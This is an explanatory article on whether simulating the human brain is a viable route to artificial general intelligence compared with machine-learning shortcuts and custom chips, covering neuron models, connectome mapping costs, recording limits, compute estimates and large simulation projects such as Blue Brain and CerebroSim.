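# Brain simulation, shortcuts and custom chips as routes to artificial general intelligence

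## What is the dispute about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do, though definitions vary. Brain simulation is one proposal for building it. The idea is to model the cells of the human brain and their connections in a computer, then run the model, which should produce intelligence because the brain is the one general intelligence that everybody agrees exists. Critics call this hopeless, or at least a waste of effort. They argue that engineers can reach the same abilities by many shortcuts that skip reproducing how a brain physically produces them, and that chips designed for machine learning speed these shortcuts up.

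### Neurons, real and artificial

A neuron is a nerve cell. It receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own along a longer fibre called the axon. The signals it sends are spikes, voltage pulses of about a millisecond that the cell fires when its inputs push its internal voltage past a threshold. Neurons signal to each other at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with use. Neuroscientists call this change plasticity, and it is the main way brains learn.

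The usual figures for a human brain are 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Both are uncertain, but an error of a factor of two would not affect the dispute. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, pointed out that the 86 billion came from four male brains, and that a later count of five female brains by the same method averaged only 67 billion. Goriely concluded that the data only narrow the average to between 61 and 99 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group made the lower count, still defends the familiar figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). For synapses, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on AI strategy, uses 170 trillion.

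An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that combines many simple units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds the products and an offset *b*, and passes the total through a fixed function *f*:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

For example, a unit with inputs 1.0 and 0.5, weights 0.8 and −0.4, and no offset has a total of 0.6. A common choice of *f* turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the unit outputs 0.6. Training means adjusting the weights and offsets, over many examples, until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are very large networks of this general kind that learn to predict text.

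The name "neural network" goes back to the 1940s, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as logical switches with thresholds. Units in artificial networks still resemble neurons in that they weigh their inputs and learn by changing the weights, but they have little else in common. A unit has no voltage, outputs a number instead of firing a pulse, and in a typical network is the same type as every other unit. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a recent survey of the field, grades brain models on several scales of biological realism. Ordinary artificial networks fall at or near the bottom of the scales for cell types, treatment of time and accuracy of the neuron model. A language model's success is therefore poor evidence that simulating neurons will work, and a failed simulation of a worm's nervous system is poor evidence against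 artificial networks.

### A ladder of closeness to biology

Proposals for building AGI differ in how much of the brain they copy.

| Route | What it takes from the brain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emulating a particular brain | The wiring and cell properties of one individual | None yet, even for a worm |
| Simulating generic brain tissue | A species' typical cell types, densities and patterns of connection | Blue Brain, a Swiss project's model of rat cortex |
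| Borrowing the brain's algorithms | A principle of how brains process information or learn, without the cells | Image-recognition networks with layers of local pattern detectors, after findings about the visual cortex |
| Ignoring the brain | Nothing | A chess program that searches through possible moves |

Brain simulation covers the top two rows and shortcuts the bottom two, but real projects don't fit neatly into these rows. For its model of 4.2 million neurons, Blue Brain placed computer-generated cells in a virtual volume, connected them where their fibres passed close together, and then pruned the connections to match measured densities, rather than using a map of an actual rat's wiring. Some fruit-fly models do use a real wiring map but represent the cells very crudely. Language models fall between borrowing and ignoring, because their units are based on an idea about neurons, while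 engineers chose most of the remaining design for how well it learned from text.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap by two Oxford researchers for emulating a human brain, sets out a finer scale of detail with eleven levels. Level 1 covers the abstract modules of classic AI, level 4 networks of spiking neurons, level 6 the concentrations of chemicals inside cells, and level 11 quantum interactions within molecules. At higher levels, a modeller needs less insight into what the parts are for but more computing power. Most of the experts whom Sandberg and Bostrom polled informally thought that emulation would need something from level 4 to level 6.

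How closely a builder copies the brain also affects the kind of system that results. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary of part of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, contrasts an emulation, which would copy the brain very closely, with a system that uses only a few key insights from brains and might be very unlike a human.

### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues, following Sandberg and Bostrom, distinguish "simulation" from "emulation", though people often use the words interchangeably. A simulation in their strict sense matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causes, at some stated level of detail.

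Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal version. Let a brain have a state *x* that changes from moment to moment under a rule *f*, given inputs *I*, and let a function *g* turn the state into outputs *O*:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G*. It simulates the brain if its outputs match the brain's within some tolerance, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain if *F* is also the same as the brain's rule *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. Taken literally, the definition is too strict, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the model no longer matches the original. But brains work despite being noisy, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise.

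Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model that learns from one person's diary. It picks up the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. A true emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom make the same point about recording everything a person sees and does, which would produce less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits over a lifetime. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the wiring of a human brain at about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, at least 85 times as much.

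This is a good argument against reconstructing a person from a diary, but a much weaker one against shortcuts to AGI, because an AGI does not need to reproduce a particular person's childhood. It needs to handle problems unlike those it was trained on, and a model trained on a large part of what humanity has written is in a different position from one trained on a single diary. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey, grants language models a little more than the diary example suggests. Schons calls them "brain simulators" in a sense, because they replicate some human behaviour, though with a different architecture.

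That usage stretches the ordinary meaning. In most writing on the subject, "brain simulation" means any computer model of neurons and their connections, however crude, and emulation is its most demanding form. Under this definition, a language model is a shortcut because no part of it represents a brain cell.

Even the demanding form can fall short of what AGI needs. The website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 lists the minimum requirements for an emulation: nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses, diverse cell types, at least a simple spiking model of each neuron, and a time resolution fine enough to capture spikes. The list doesn't include plasticity, so a model could qualify as a minimal emulation and still be unable to learn.

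### Why simulation looked like the safe route

The 2008 roadmap combined two lines of work. The first was the mathematical modelling of neurons. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations describing how currents through a cell's membrane produce a spike, and modellers later joined such cells into networks. Sandberg and Bostrom's catalogue of large simulations includes one of 100 neurons from 1982 and one of 1,200 from 1992. The 1992 model took 325 minutes of computer time to simulate 1.5 seconds of biological time, which is 13,000 times slower than real time. By 2006 Blue Brain had simulated 10,000 detailed neurons on a supercomputer.

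The other line was speculation about moving minds into machines. In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined people replacing their brain cells one by one with synthetic parts. Sixty years later the computer scientist Ralph Merkle wrote what Sandberg and Bostrom consider the first careful technical analysis, and predicted that a full map of the human brain's cellular connections was only a few decades away. (The largest piece anyone has mapped at that resolution so far is about a cubic millimetre.) The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised the idea in his book *Mind Children*, and in 1994 the economist Robin Hanson asked what copyable minds would do to an economy. In May 2007 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a two-day workshop for neuroscientists, scanning experts and computer scientists, and the roadmap grew out of a paper circulated there.

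Brain emulation appealed to people because it seemed to need no theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that an emulator requires only a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. Researchers would not have to understand why a patch of cortex is organised as it is, or how thought arises from it, because the behaviour would emerge if the parts were right. The distance to the goal also looked measurable, since researchers could count the neurons, estimate the scanning and computing required, and extrapolate. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that AI had no clear metric of how far it was from success.

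That contrast was fair in 2008, though emulation needs more theory than it may seem to. Sandberg and Bostrom say it takes some functional understanding, because someone must decide which data matter and recognise when a model has gone wrong. They also list assumptions that could fail. The most important is scale separation, the assumption that somewhere between atoms and the whole brain there is a level below which the details stop mattering. A laser has such a level, so physicists can predict its light without following every atom. Turbulent fluid has no such level, and if the brain is like it in this respect, a model that leaves out the smallest scales cannot be an emulation.

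### Three meanings of "hopeless"

A critic who calls brain simulation hopeless may mean that it is impossible, that it will come too late, or that it is unnecessary, and different evidence is relevant to each claim.

The strongest objection to whole-brain emulation is that it is impossible. The best-known form of this objection rejects the premise that the mind is a computer. An essay in The New Atlantis, an American magazine, notes that AI research and whole-brain emulation both start from that premise, so the objection applies to both. Even if the premise is false, AGI might still be possible, since a machine could do the work of a mind without being one. A failure of scale separation would rule out emulation but leave the shortcuts unaffected.

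The claim that brain emulation will come too late depends on when emulation arrives and when AGI does. According to the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, scientists now regard human brain emulation as a matter of "when, not if", but probably a few decades off. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts expert estimates in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and forecasts AGI within twenty years and probably within five to ten. The conclusion depends at least as much on the AGI forecast as on the neuroscience. It also assumes that funding stays modest. The memo says that spending on the scale of today's AI investment would bring emulation closer, but that such spending is unlikely to come in time.

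The objection that brain simulation is unnecessary would hold even if the engineering went well. The same memo argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for intellectual work, because they would cost orders of magnitude more to run. This objection applies only to simulation as a route to AGI. A neuroscientist who wants to test an Alzheimer's treatment on a digital brain could not use a cheaper chatbot instead.

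Critics often switch from one meaning to another. A common example is the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but nobody has yet built a convincing digital worm. Forty years of slow progress with about 300 neurons is a serious reason to expect human emulation to come late. It does not show that emulation is impossible, and it has no bearing on whether AGI needs it.

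The rival claim is that several routes to AGI avoid copying biology, that at least one of them will get there, and that machine-learning hardware speeds them up. This hardware is mainly GPUs, which are programmable chips with thousands of small arithmetic units, and custom chips such as the TPU, which Google designed for neural networks. Brain modellers use GPUs too, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single one can now simulate an entire insect-scale nervous system. The chips therefore count against brain simulation only if they help the shortcuts considerably more.

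By December 2026, the shortcuts have come far enough that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have both said that AGI is here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither defined the term. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted their remarks, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests the ability to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments. It scored 99.9% with a setup that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next.

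## What would it take to simulate a human brain?

Simulating a human brain involves recording what its neurons do, mapping how they connect, and running equations that compute activity from the map. Zanichelli and colleagues organise their survey around these three tasks and estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. A model of one particular person would need recordings and a map from that person's own brain. A generic human model could combine measurements from many brains, but researchers would still have to take those measurements.

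### Recording activity

Modellers use recordings to set unknown numbers, such as how easily each cell fires, and to test the finished model. The ideal recording would capture every spike from every neuron, for a long time, while the animal behaves freely. Nobody has come close in any species. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet captured single spikes from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The nearest attempts cover about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish, which has some 100,000 neurons, and about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Such recordings typically take 1 to 30 images a second, too few to detect single spikes.

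Scanners that work from outside the skull are far too coarse. Functional MRI, the most familiar, tracks blood oxygen instead of spikes. Even at a resolution of one millimetre, it averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, and its signal takes about ten seconds to rise and fall.

Electrodes inside the brain detect individual spikes to the millisecond, but only from cells close to the probe. A typical experiment covers hundreds to a few thousand neurons. To reach more cells, researchers use calcium imaging. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it fires, so they give the animal a gene for a protein that glows when it binds calcium, and film the glow through a microscope. One version of this technique has covered a million neurons in mouse cortex at once, but it took only two images a second. The protein also responds slowly. A common variety takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half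 its brightness and 150 to fade by half, so spikes in quick succession blur together.

Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond directly to a cell's voltage, and it can show single spikes. But its signals are much fainter, and the strong light needed to see them damages cells, which usually limits a session to minutes. The largest demonstrations cover tens of thousands of neurons in zebrafish larvae.

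Neural recordings now gather about 100 times as much data per second as in 2008, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who multiply the number of neurons recorded by the sampling rate. But the trend is unlikely to continue to the scale of a human brain, because tissue scatters light. Microscopes can distinguish single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. Optical methods also require genetic changes to the neurons, which is why single-cell recordings in people rely on electrodes. In one study, surgeons inserted high-density probes during brain operations and recorded up to about 100 neurons at a time for 10 to 20 minutes.

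Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a complete recording of a human brain at this resolution is "permanently out of reach". For mice, they mention one speculative workaround called "neural dust", tiny implants scattered through the brain that would be powered and read out by ultrasound. So far researchers have only shown it working in the peripheral nerves and muscles of rodents. "Permanently" may be too strong, but nobody has a credible plan for recording 86 billion neurons.

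Chemical signals are even harder to record. Besides sending fast signals at synapses, neurons release neuromodulators, such as dopamine, which change how whole groups of cells respond over seconds to hours. Researchers have working sensors for about 12 to 15 neuromodulators, while chemical analyses of the mouse brain have found between 500 and 850 peptides, about half of which are classical signalling peptides.

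### Mapping the wiring

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and making one destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then stacks the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. The images have to be sharp enough to show the thinnest axons, which are about 50 nanometres wide. At 20 nanometres per slice, an axon one millimetre long runs through 50,000 images, and losing it in any one of them spoils the trace.

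Tracing software makes two kinds of error. A split breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge joins parts of different neurons. People then find and correct these errors, which is called proofreading. *Autoproof* (2025), a paper on automating this work, explains that nobody can guarantee every part of a large map is right. Teams instead aim for a certain level of completeness, usually measured by the share of synapses that belong to neurons traced well enough to identify.

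The cost of mapping neurons has fallen steeply. The team that mapped the worm spent 15 years tracing its neurons with coloured pens on printed images. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. The first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, from 2024, contains about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses, and took 33 person-years of proofreading. A larger map covers both the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, in a single male. *Male CNS Connectome*, the project page from Janelia, the American research campus that led the work, describes the map as seamless. That matters to modellers because movement commands pass from the brain through the cord. The team released the data in 2025 and published the full account in September 2026. Google Research's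 *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. It has about 166,000 neurons, roughly one for every 500,000 in a human brain.

Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. The largest from a mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain, in which software found 523 million synapses. By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected errors in the traced axons of about 1,700 of its 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Software identified about 16,000 cells in it, and the first release included 104 that people had fully checked, which took more than three and a half hours per cell.

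#### What a whole brain would cost

For a whole mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, proofreading would be the largest expense. A 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated $200–300 million for imaging, with 20 microscopes running for about five years, and $7–21 billion for proofreading (cited in Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*). E11 Bio (2024), a research organisation that develops mapping tools, says that proofreading makes up more than 95% of the total cost. Zanichelli and colleagues say only that proofreading would cost "upwards of $1 billion". The Wellcome range works out at $100 to $300 per neuron, which is at or below what Zanichelli and colleagues report for the cells that are hardest to proofread today. A single pyramidal cell, a common type in the cortex with a long and finely branched axon, takes about 40 hours to proofread, or $400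 at outsourced wages.

AI is now reducing this cost. PATHFINDER, a 2025 system, proposes many ways of joining the fragments of a neuron, then uses a separate network with a wider view to judge whether each result has a plausible shape. *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER* reports a test on all the axons in a sample of mouse cortex. The system made about a tenth as many errors as earlier methods, and made proofreading up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain. If that speedup held throughout the brain, the cost of proofreading would fall from $7–21 billion to $83–250 million, about the same as the cost of imaging.

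The figure of 84 is a maximum from one high-quality dataset, and brains contain many kinds of tissue. General-purpose AI models may help too. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) tests them on identifying fragments, repairing splits and detecting merges, but describes the human effort still needed for proofreading as extraordinary. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) argue that AI will drive much of the further progress in brain mapping, and the evidence already supports this for tracing.

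Another approach is to make neurons easier to tell apart. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in the mouse hippocampus. Viruses carry genes for 18 marker proteins into the neurons, and each cell makes its own combination of them. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same cell, even if the tissue between them is missing. The team also uses a gel to swell the tissue to five times its original width, so that they can read the markers with light microscopes. Automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with this method as with single-colour labelling. But the viruses have to reach nearly every neuron while the animal is alive, and one of the better viruses for injection into the blood reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells. Using the method on a person would require genetically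 modifying their brain before death.

Cheaper tracing doesn't reduce the cost of scanning either. Zanichelli and colleagues report that scanning a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds. By their figures, 20 of the fastest machines would need about four years to scan a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres at a resolution of 10 nanometres, which is 80 machine-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times that volume, so it would take about 190,000 machine-years. Finishing in a decade would require 19,000 machines running at the top of their usual speed range, or 38,000 at the bottom. At $0.5–10 million each, 30,000 microscopes would cost between $15 billion and $300 billion. Proofreading 86 billion neurons would add $100–300 billion, even at the Wellcome price per neuron with PATHFINDER's best speed-up.

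Compression makes data storage less of an obstacle. The raw images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), while the world's total storage capacity in 2025 was around 16 zettabytes. Compression can already shrink such images 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would reduce the total to about 16–22 exabytes (an exabyte is a thousandth of a zettabyte). Large commercial data centres can store several exabytes each.

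### Running the model

Once modellers have a map, they need an equation for each neuron. The simplest one in wide use that produces spikes is the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R I(t)

When u reaches a threshold θ, the neuron spikes and u returns to a reset value.

Here *u* is the voltage across the cell's membrane, and du/dt is how fast it changes. The term −(u − u_rest) is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards its resting value *u_rest*, more strongly the further away it is. *I(t)* is the current flowing into the cell at time *t*, and the resistance *R* determines how far a given current moves the voltage. The larger the time constant τ, the more slowly the voltage responds.

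For example, a neuron might rest at −70 millivolts, spike when it reaches a threshold of −55 and then reset to −70, with R = 10 megaohms and τ = 20 milliseconds. A steady current of 1.4 nanoamps pushes the voltage towards −56, which is 14 millivolts above rest but below the threshold, so the neuron never fires. A current of 2 nanoamps pushes the voltage towards −50. It crosses the threshold after 20 × ln(20/5) ≈ 28 milliseconds, resets and starts climbing again, so the neuron spikes about 36 times a second.

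In a network, most of the current comes from other neurons:

I_i(t) = Σ_j w_ij s_j(t)

The current into neuron *i* is a sum over all the neurons *j* that connect to it. Each contributes a brief pulse *s_j* after it spikes, multiplied by the strength *w_ij* of the synapse. Negative strengths represent synapses that make neuron *i* less likely to fire.

A computer advances the model in small time steps, which reduces the voltage equation to u_new = a·u + b·I + c. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* are worked out in advance, so each step takes two multiplications and two additions. That is 4 operations per millisecond with steps of one millisecond, or 40 with steps of a tenth of a millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues give the same range.

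#### More detailed neurons

The leaky model inserts spikes by rule. The Hodgkin–Huxley model derives them from the membrane currents:

C du/dt = −g_Na m³h (u − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (u − E_K) − g_L (u − E_L) + I(t)

*C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The first three terms on the right are the sodium current, the potassium current and a general leak current. Sodium and potassium flow through ion channels, proteins that open and close pores in the membrane. Each *g* is the maximum flow that the channels allow, and each *E* is the voltage at which that current would stop. The variables *m*, *h* and *n* lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels are open. Each has its own voltage-dependent equation. This model reproduces the shape of real spikes, but the extra variables require far more computation.

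Both models treat the neuron as a single point, though real neurons have long branches in which signals can interact before they reach the cell body. Multi-compartment models divide the cell into segments, give each segment its own Hodgkin–Huxley-type equation, and add the currents that flow between neighbouring segments. Some use thousands of segments, although two to five may be enough for many purposes. The Izhikevich model is a compromise that needs little computation and uses a second variable to let a point neuron fire in bursts and other realistic patterns.

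| Model | What it tracks in each neuron | Operations per millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | Voltage | 4–40 |
| Izhikevich | Voltage and a recovery variable | 10–40, or up to thousands for high accuracy |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | Voltage and three channel variables | A few hundred to well over 1,000 |
| Five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley | The same, for each of five segments | About five times as many |

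#### Scaling up to a human brain

Computing power is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain in real time takes 300,000 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. The low figures are for leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and the high ones are for five-compartment neurons whose synapses also weaken or strengthen briefly with use. Even 300,000 FLOP/s is far more than the 40,000 needed for the neuron equation itself, because each neuron has many synapses and updating them often takes most of the computation.

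Multiplying by 86 billion neurons gives a rough figure for a human:

- Computing: 86 × 10⁹ × (0.3 to 4 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- Memory: 86 × 10⁹ × (15 to 30 kilobytes) ≈ 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes

El Capitan, an American supercomputer, can perform 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, so on paper it could run either version. On GPUs, memory is a tighter limit than speed. A single Blackwell Ultra, a recent Nvidia chip, is fast enough to simulate a mouse brain, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the simulation would need four to eight of them. A human brain would need 4,500 to 9,000 for memory alone, and the neurons on different chips would have to exchange signals constantly.

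Those signals are one reason the real requirement would be higher. An ordinary simulation updates every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times a second, and the links between chips can slow it down even when the chips could do more arithmetic. Event-driven programs update a synapse only when a spike arrives, which could cut the arithmetic by a factor of roughly 100. They save less in densely connected networks where many neurons fire at once.

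The calculation also assumes that human neurons have as many synapses as mouse neurons, and it leaves out neuromodulators and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. It covers running a finished model but not fitting one to data, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider too variable to estimate. The calculation omits lasting plasticity, so the simulated brain could not form new memories.

The 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom gave a much wider range for a human brain, from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s. Most of this spread comes from uncertainty about how much detail matters, which faster computers cannot resolve. More detail means more parts to track, more calculation for each part and often shorter time steps, and these multiply. For example, simulating 1,000 segments per neuron, with 1,000 operations per segment every millisecond, would take about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or roughly 50 El Capitans, before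 counting synapses. Tracking the molecules inside each segment would raise that by many more factors of ten. At the extreme, simulations that track individual atoms usually cover only billionths of a second, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider them unrealistic for even a single neuron.

### Why a connectome does not fix the model

For the leaky integrate-and-fire network, a connectome shows which of the strengths *w_ij* are not zero, but not their values or each cell's resistance, time constant and threshold. Electron microscopes show shapes well but molecules poorly, so most of the numbers in the equations must come from other sources.

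Some of the missing details can be inferred from images. Experiments in mouse cortex have found that larger synapses are reliably stronger, so an image contains information about strength. The images also give some indication of whether a synapse excites or inhibits. Models of the fruit fly that rely mostly on wiring have correctly predicted the behaviour of a few circuits, so the missing details do not always matter. Ion channels are harder to infer, because two neurons of the same shape can contain different mixtures of them and respond differently to the same input.

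Neuromodulators can bypass the wiring. In one experiment on the worm, researchers used light to activate neurons one at a time while recording from others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance from any synapse.

A connectome also shows a changing brain at only one moment. A model that learns needs rules for how its synapses change. Under one commonly proposed rule, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens when the order is reversed. The simple version of this rule does not account for how the effect depends on firing rate and bursts of spikes. Current methods mostly cannot track such changes in living tissue.

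Recordings fill in some of the missing numbers, but different sets of numbers can produce the same activity. Suppose neuron A has a resistance of 10 megaohms and receives 2 nanoamps through its synapses, while neuron B has a resistance of 20 megaohms and receives 1 nanoamp, and the two are otherwise identical. Both have R × I = 20 millivolts, so both fire 36 times a second, and recordings of their spikes would look the same. If an experimenter injects an extra 0.5 nanoamps into each, A speeds up to about 55 spikes a second and B to about 72. A model of A with B's values would therefore match the original recording perfectly but predict the wrong firing rate after the injection.

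For this reason, modellers want experiments that alter neurons' activity as well as record it. The usual tool is optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that researchers can switch them on or off. A connectome can reduce the number of pairs to test. A fly's 140,000 brain neurons form about 20 billion pairs, counting each direction separately, but only about 0.01% of the pairs share a synapse. If unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other, that leaves around 2 million pairs to test. The worm results suggest that this assumption is only partly true.

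Nobody can carry out such a programme on every neuron of a mouse or a person. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and using that to infer how the neurons in larger brains behave. Maps that record molecules as well as shapes would help. The proposal works only if rules learned from fish, flies or small samples of mammalian tissue also hold for a whole mammalian brain, which nobody has tested at scale.

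### Data or computing power

For models built from spiking neurons, data is scarcer than computing power, most clearly for the worm. Simulating its nervous system takes a tiny fraction of one GPU, and its wiring has long been public. But *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026), an essay in The Transmitter that proposes the worm as the first target for modelling a whole brain from its parts, still presents how molecules produce the activity of its neurons as something to discover. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that models that learn the worm's activity from recordings alone would need almost ten times as many recordings as exist to be highly predictive.

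The same imbalance appears in larger brains. A handful of GPUs could hold a simple mouse model, but the wiring map it needs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at best. Enough funding could produce that map and, in principle, a human one. Activity data is scarcer than wiring data because no current method can record every neuron in either brain.

Computing power would become the limit if a faithful model had to follow molecules. Simulating a human brain that way would take 10³⁰ FLOP/s, or more than 500 billion El Capitan supercomputers. Finding out whether that much detail is necessary requires collecting data, and small animals are the obvious place to start. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would probably cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and could happen within the decade.

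## What have brain simulations achieved so far?

Most brain simulation projects have pursued either size or fidelity. Supercomputer teams have simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains, but they generate most of the wiring at random. Other teams start from the real wiring of a worm's or fly's much smaller nervous system and check their models against living animals.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

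Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005. In 2009 he told a conference in Oxford that scientists could build a human brain within ten years. The project's best-known result came in 2015, when the team simulated about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. They had recorded and traced a sample of real cells, sorted them into types, and generated the rest of the tissue from those types. The model reproduced several experimental findings that the team had not tuned it to match. The team built the model of 4.2 million neurons later. The Swiss government paid about 20 million francs a year for Blue Brain, which ended in December 2024.

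Markram also won European money for a bigger plan. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion. One of its central aims was to simulate the whole human brain. Nine months later, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticised the project's narrow focus and management and threatened a boycott. A mediator largely agreed with them, and the project replaced its leadership and turned from whole-brain simulation to building research tools. It finished in September 2023, after spending about €600 million, without producing a working simulation of a human brain. It did produce a detailed atlas of the human brain, two large computers whose circuits imitate spiking neurons, and EBRAINS, an online platform for brain data and models.

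In *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault concludes from a decade of large neuroscience projects that governance and clear vision matter, and that outsiders can often judge both early on. The open letter of 2014 is a good example. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, a 2026 paper on virtual animals, calls Blue Brain a "failed" mega-project. That is a fair description of the ten-year promise but harsh on the 2015 model, which did what its builders said it did. The same reviewer doubts that adding detail to biological models will alone produce deeper insight, and nothing in Blue Brain's record contradicts that.

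### Simulations at the scale of a whole brain

Faster computers have since allowed much larger simulations. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the current record holder and gives the sizes of its two main predecessors. A node is one of the many separate computers that make up a supercomputer.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Brain, human scale (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs |
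| Mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku, in Japan |
| CerebroSim, human scale (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of LineShine, in China |

The mouse cortex simulation has the fewest neurons but models them in by far the most detail, dividing each cell into many compartments and tracking the voltage and ion flows in all of them. The Allen Institute supplied measurements of cell types and the connections between regions, and a group led by Tadashi Yamazaki at Japan's University of Electro-Communications helped turn them into a simulation of 86 connected regions. The wiring follows these measurements statistically and doesn't copy any one mouse.

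Each second of simulated activity took up to 32 seconds to compute. That is fast enough to study a seizure but too slow to study learning that takes a mouse a week, because the simulation would occupy almost the whole of Fugaku for up to seven months. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model at the Allen Institute, rightly called it "a technical milestone". The Allen Institute suggests using it for virtual experiments on epilepsy and Alzheimer's disease, but these have not been done yet.

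The Digital Brain, from a team at Fudan University in Shanghai led by Wenlian Lu and Jianfeng Feng, has much simpler neurons but was the first of the three to reach human scale. The team based its wiring on MRI scans, then adjusted the model until its simulated blood-oxygen signal resembled the one in a real person's functional MRI. The two signals correlated closely at rest, and the model also responded to input in a visual task. The model is tied more closely to human data than most large simulations, but matching a scan is a weak test of the neurons because many different firing patterns would produce the same scan. The match is also less impressive because the team tuned the model to produce it.

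#### What CerebroSim's "brain" consists of

CerebroSim has twice as many synapses as the Digital Brain and about as many as the usual estimate for a human brain. Its builders, most of them at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, constructed the network from two kinds of MRI scan and a set of probability distributions, without a map of its synapses.

The first scan shows how much grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the neurons' cell bodies, lies in each voxel, a small block of brain. Feng and colleagues assigned neurons to each voxel in proportion to its grey matter. This put 16 billion neurons into 18,432 voxels of cortex, or about 870,000 per voxel. The other 70 billion went into only 1,536 voxels for the rest of the brain, including the cerebellum, or about 46 million per voxel.

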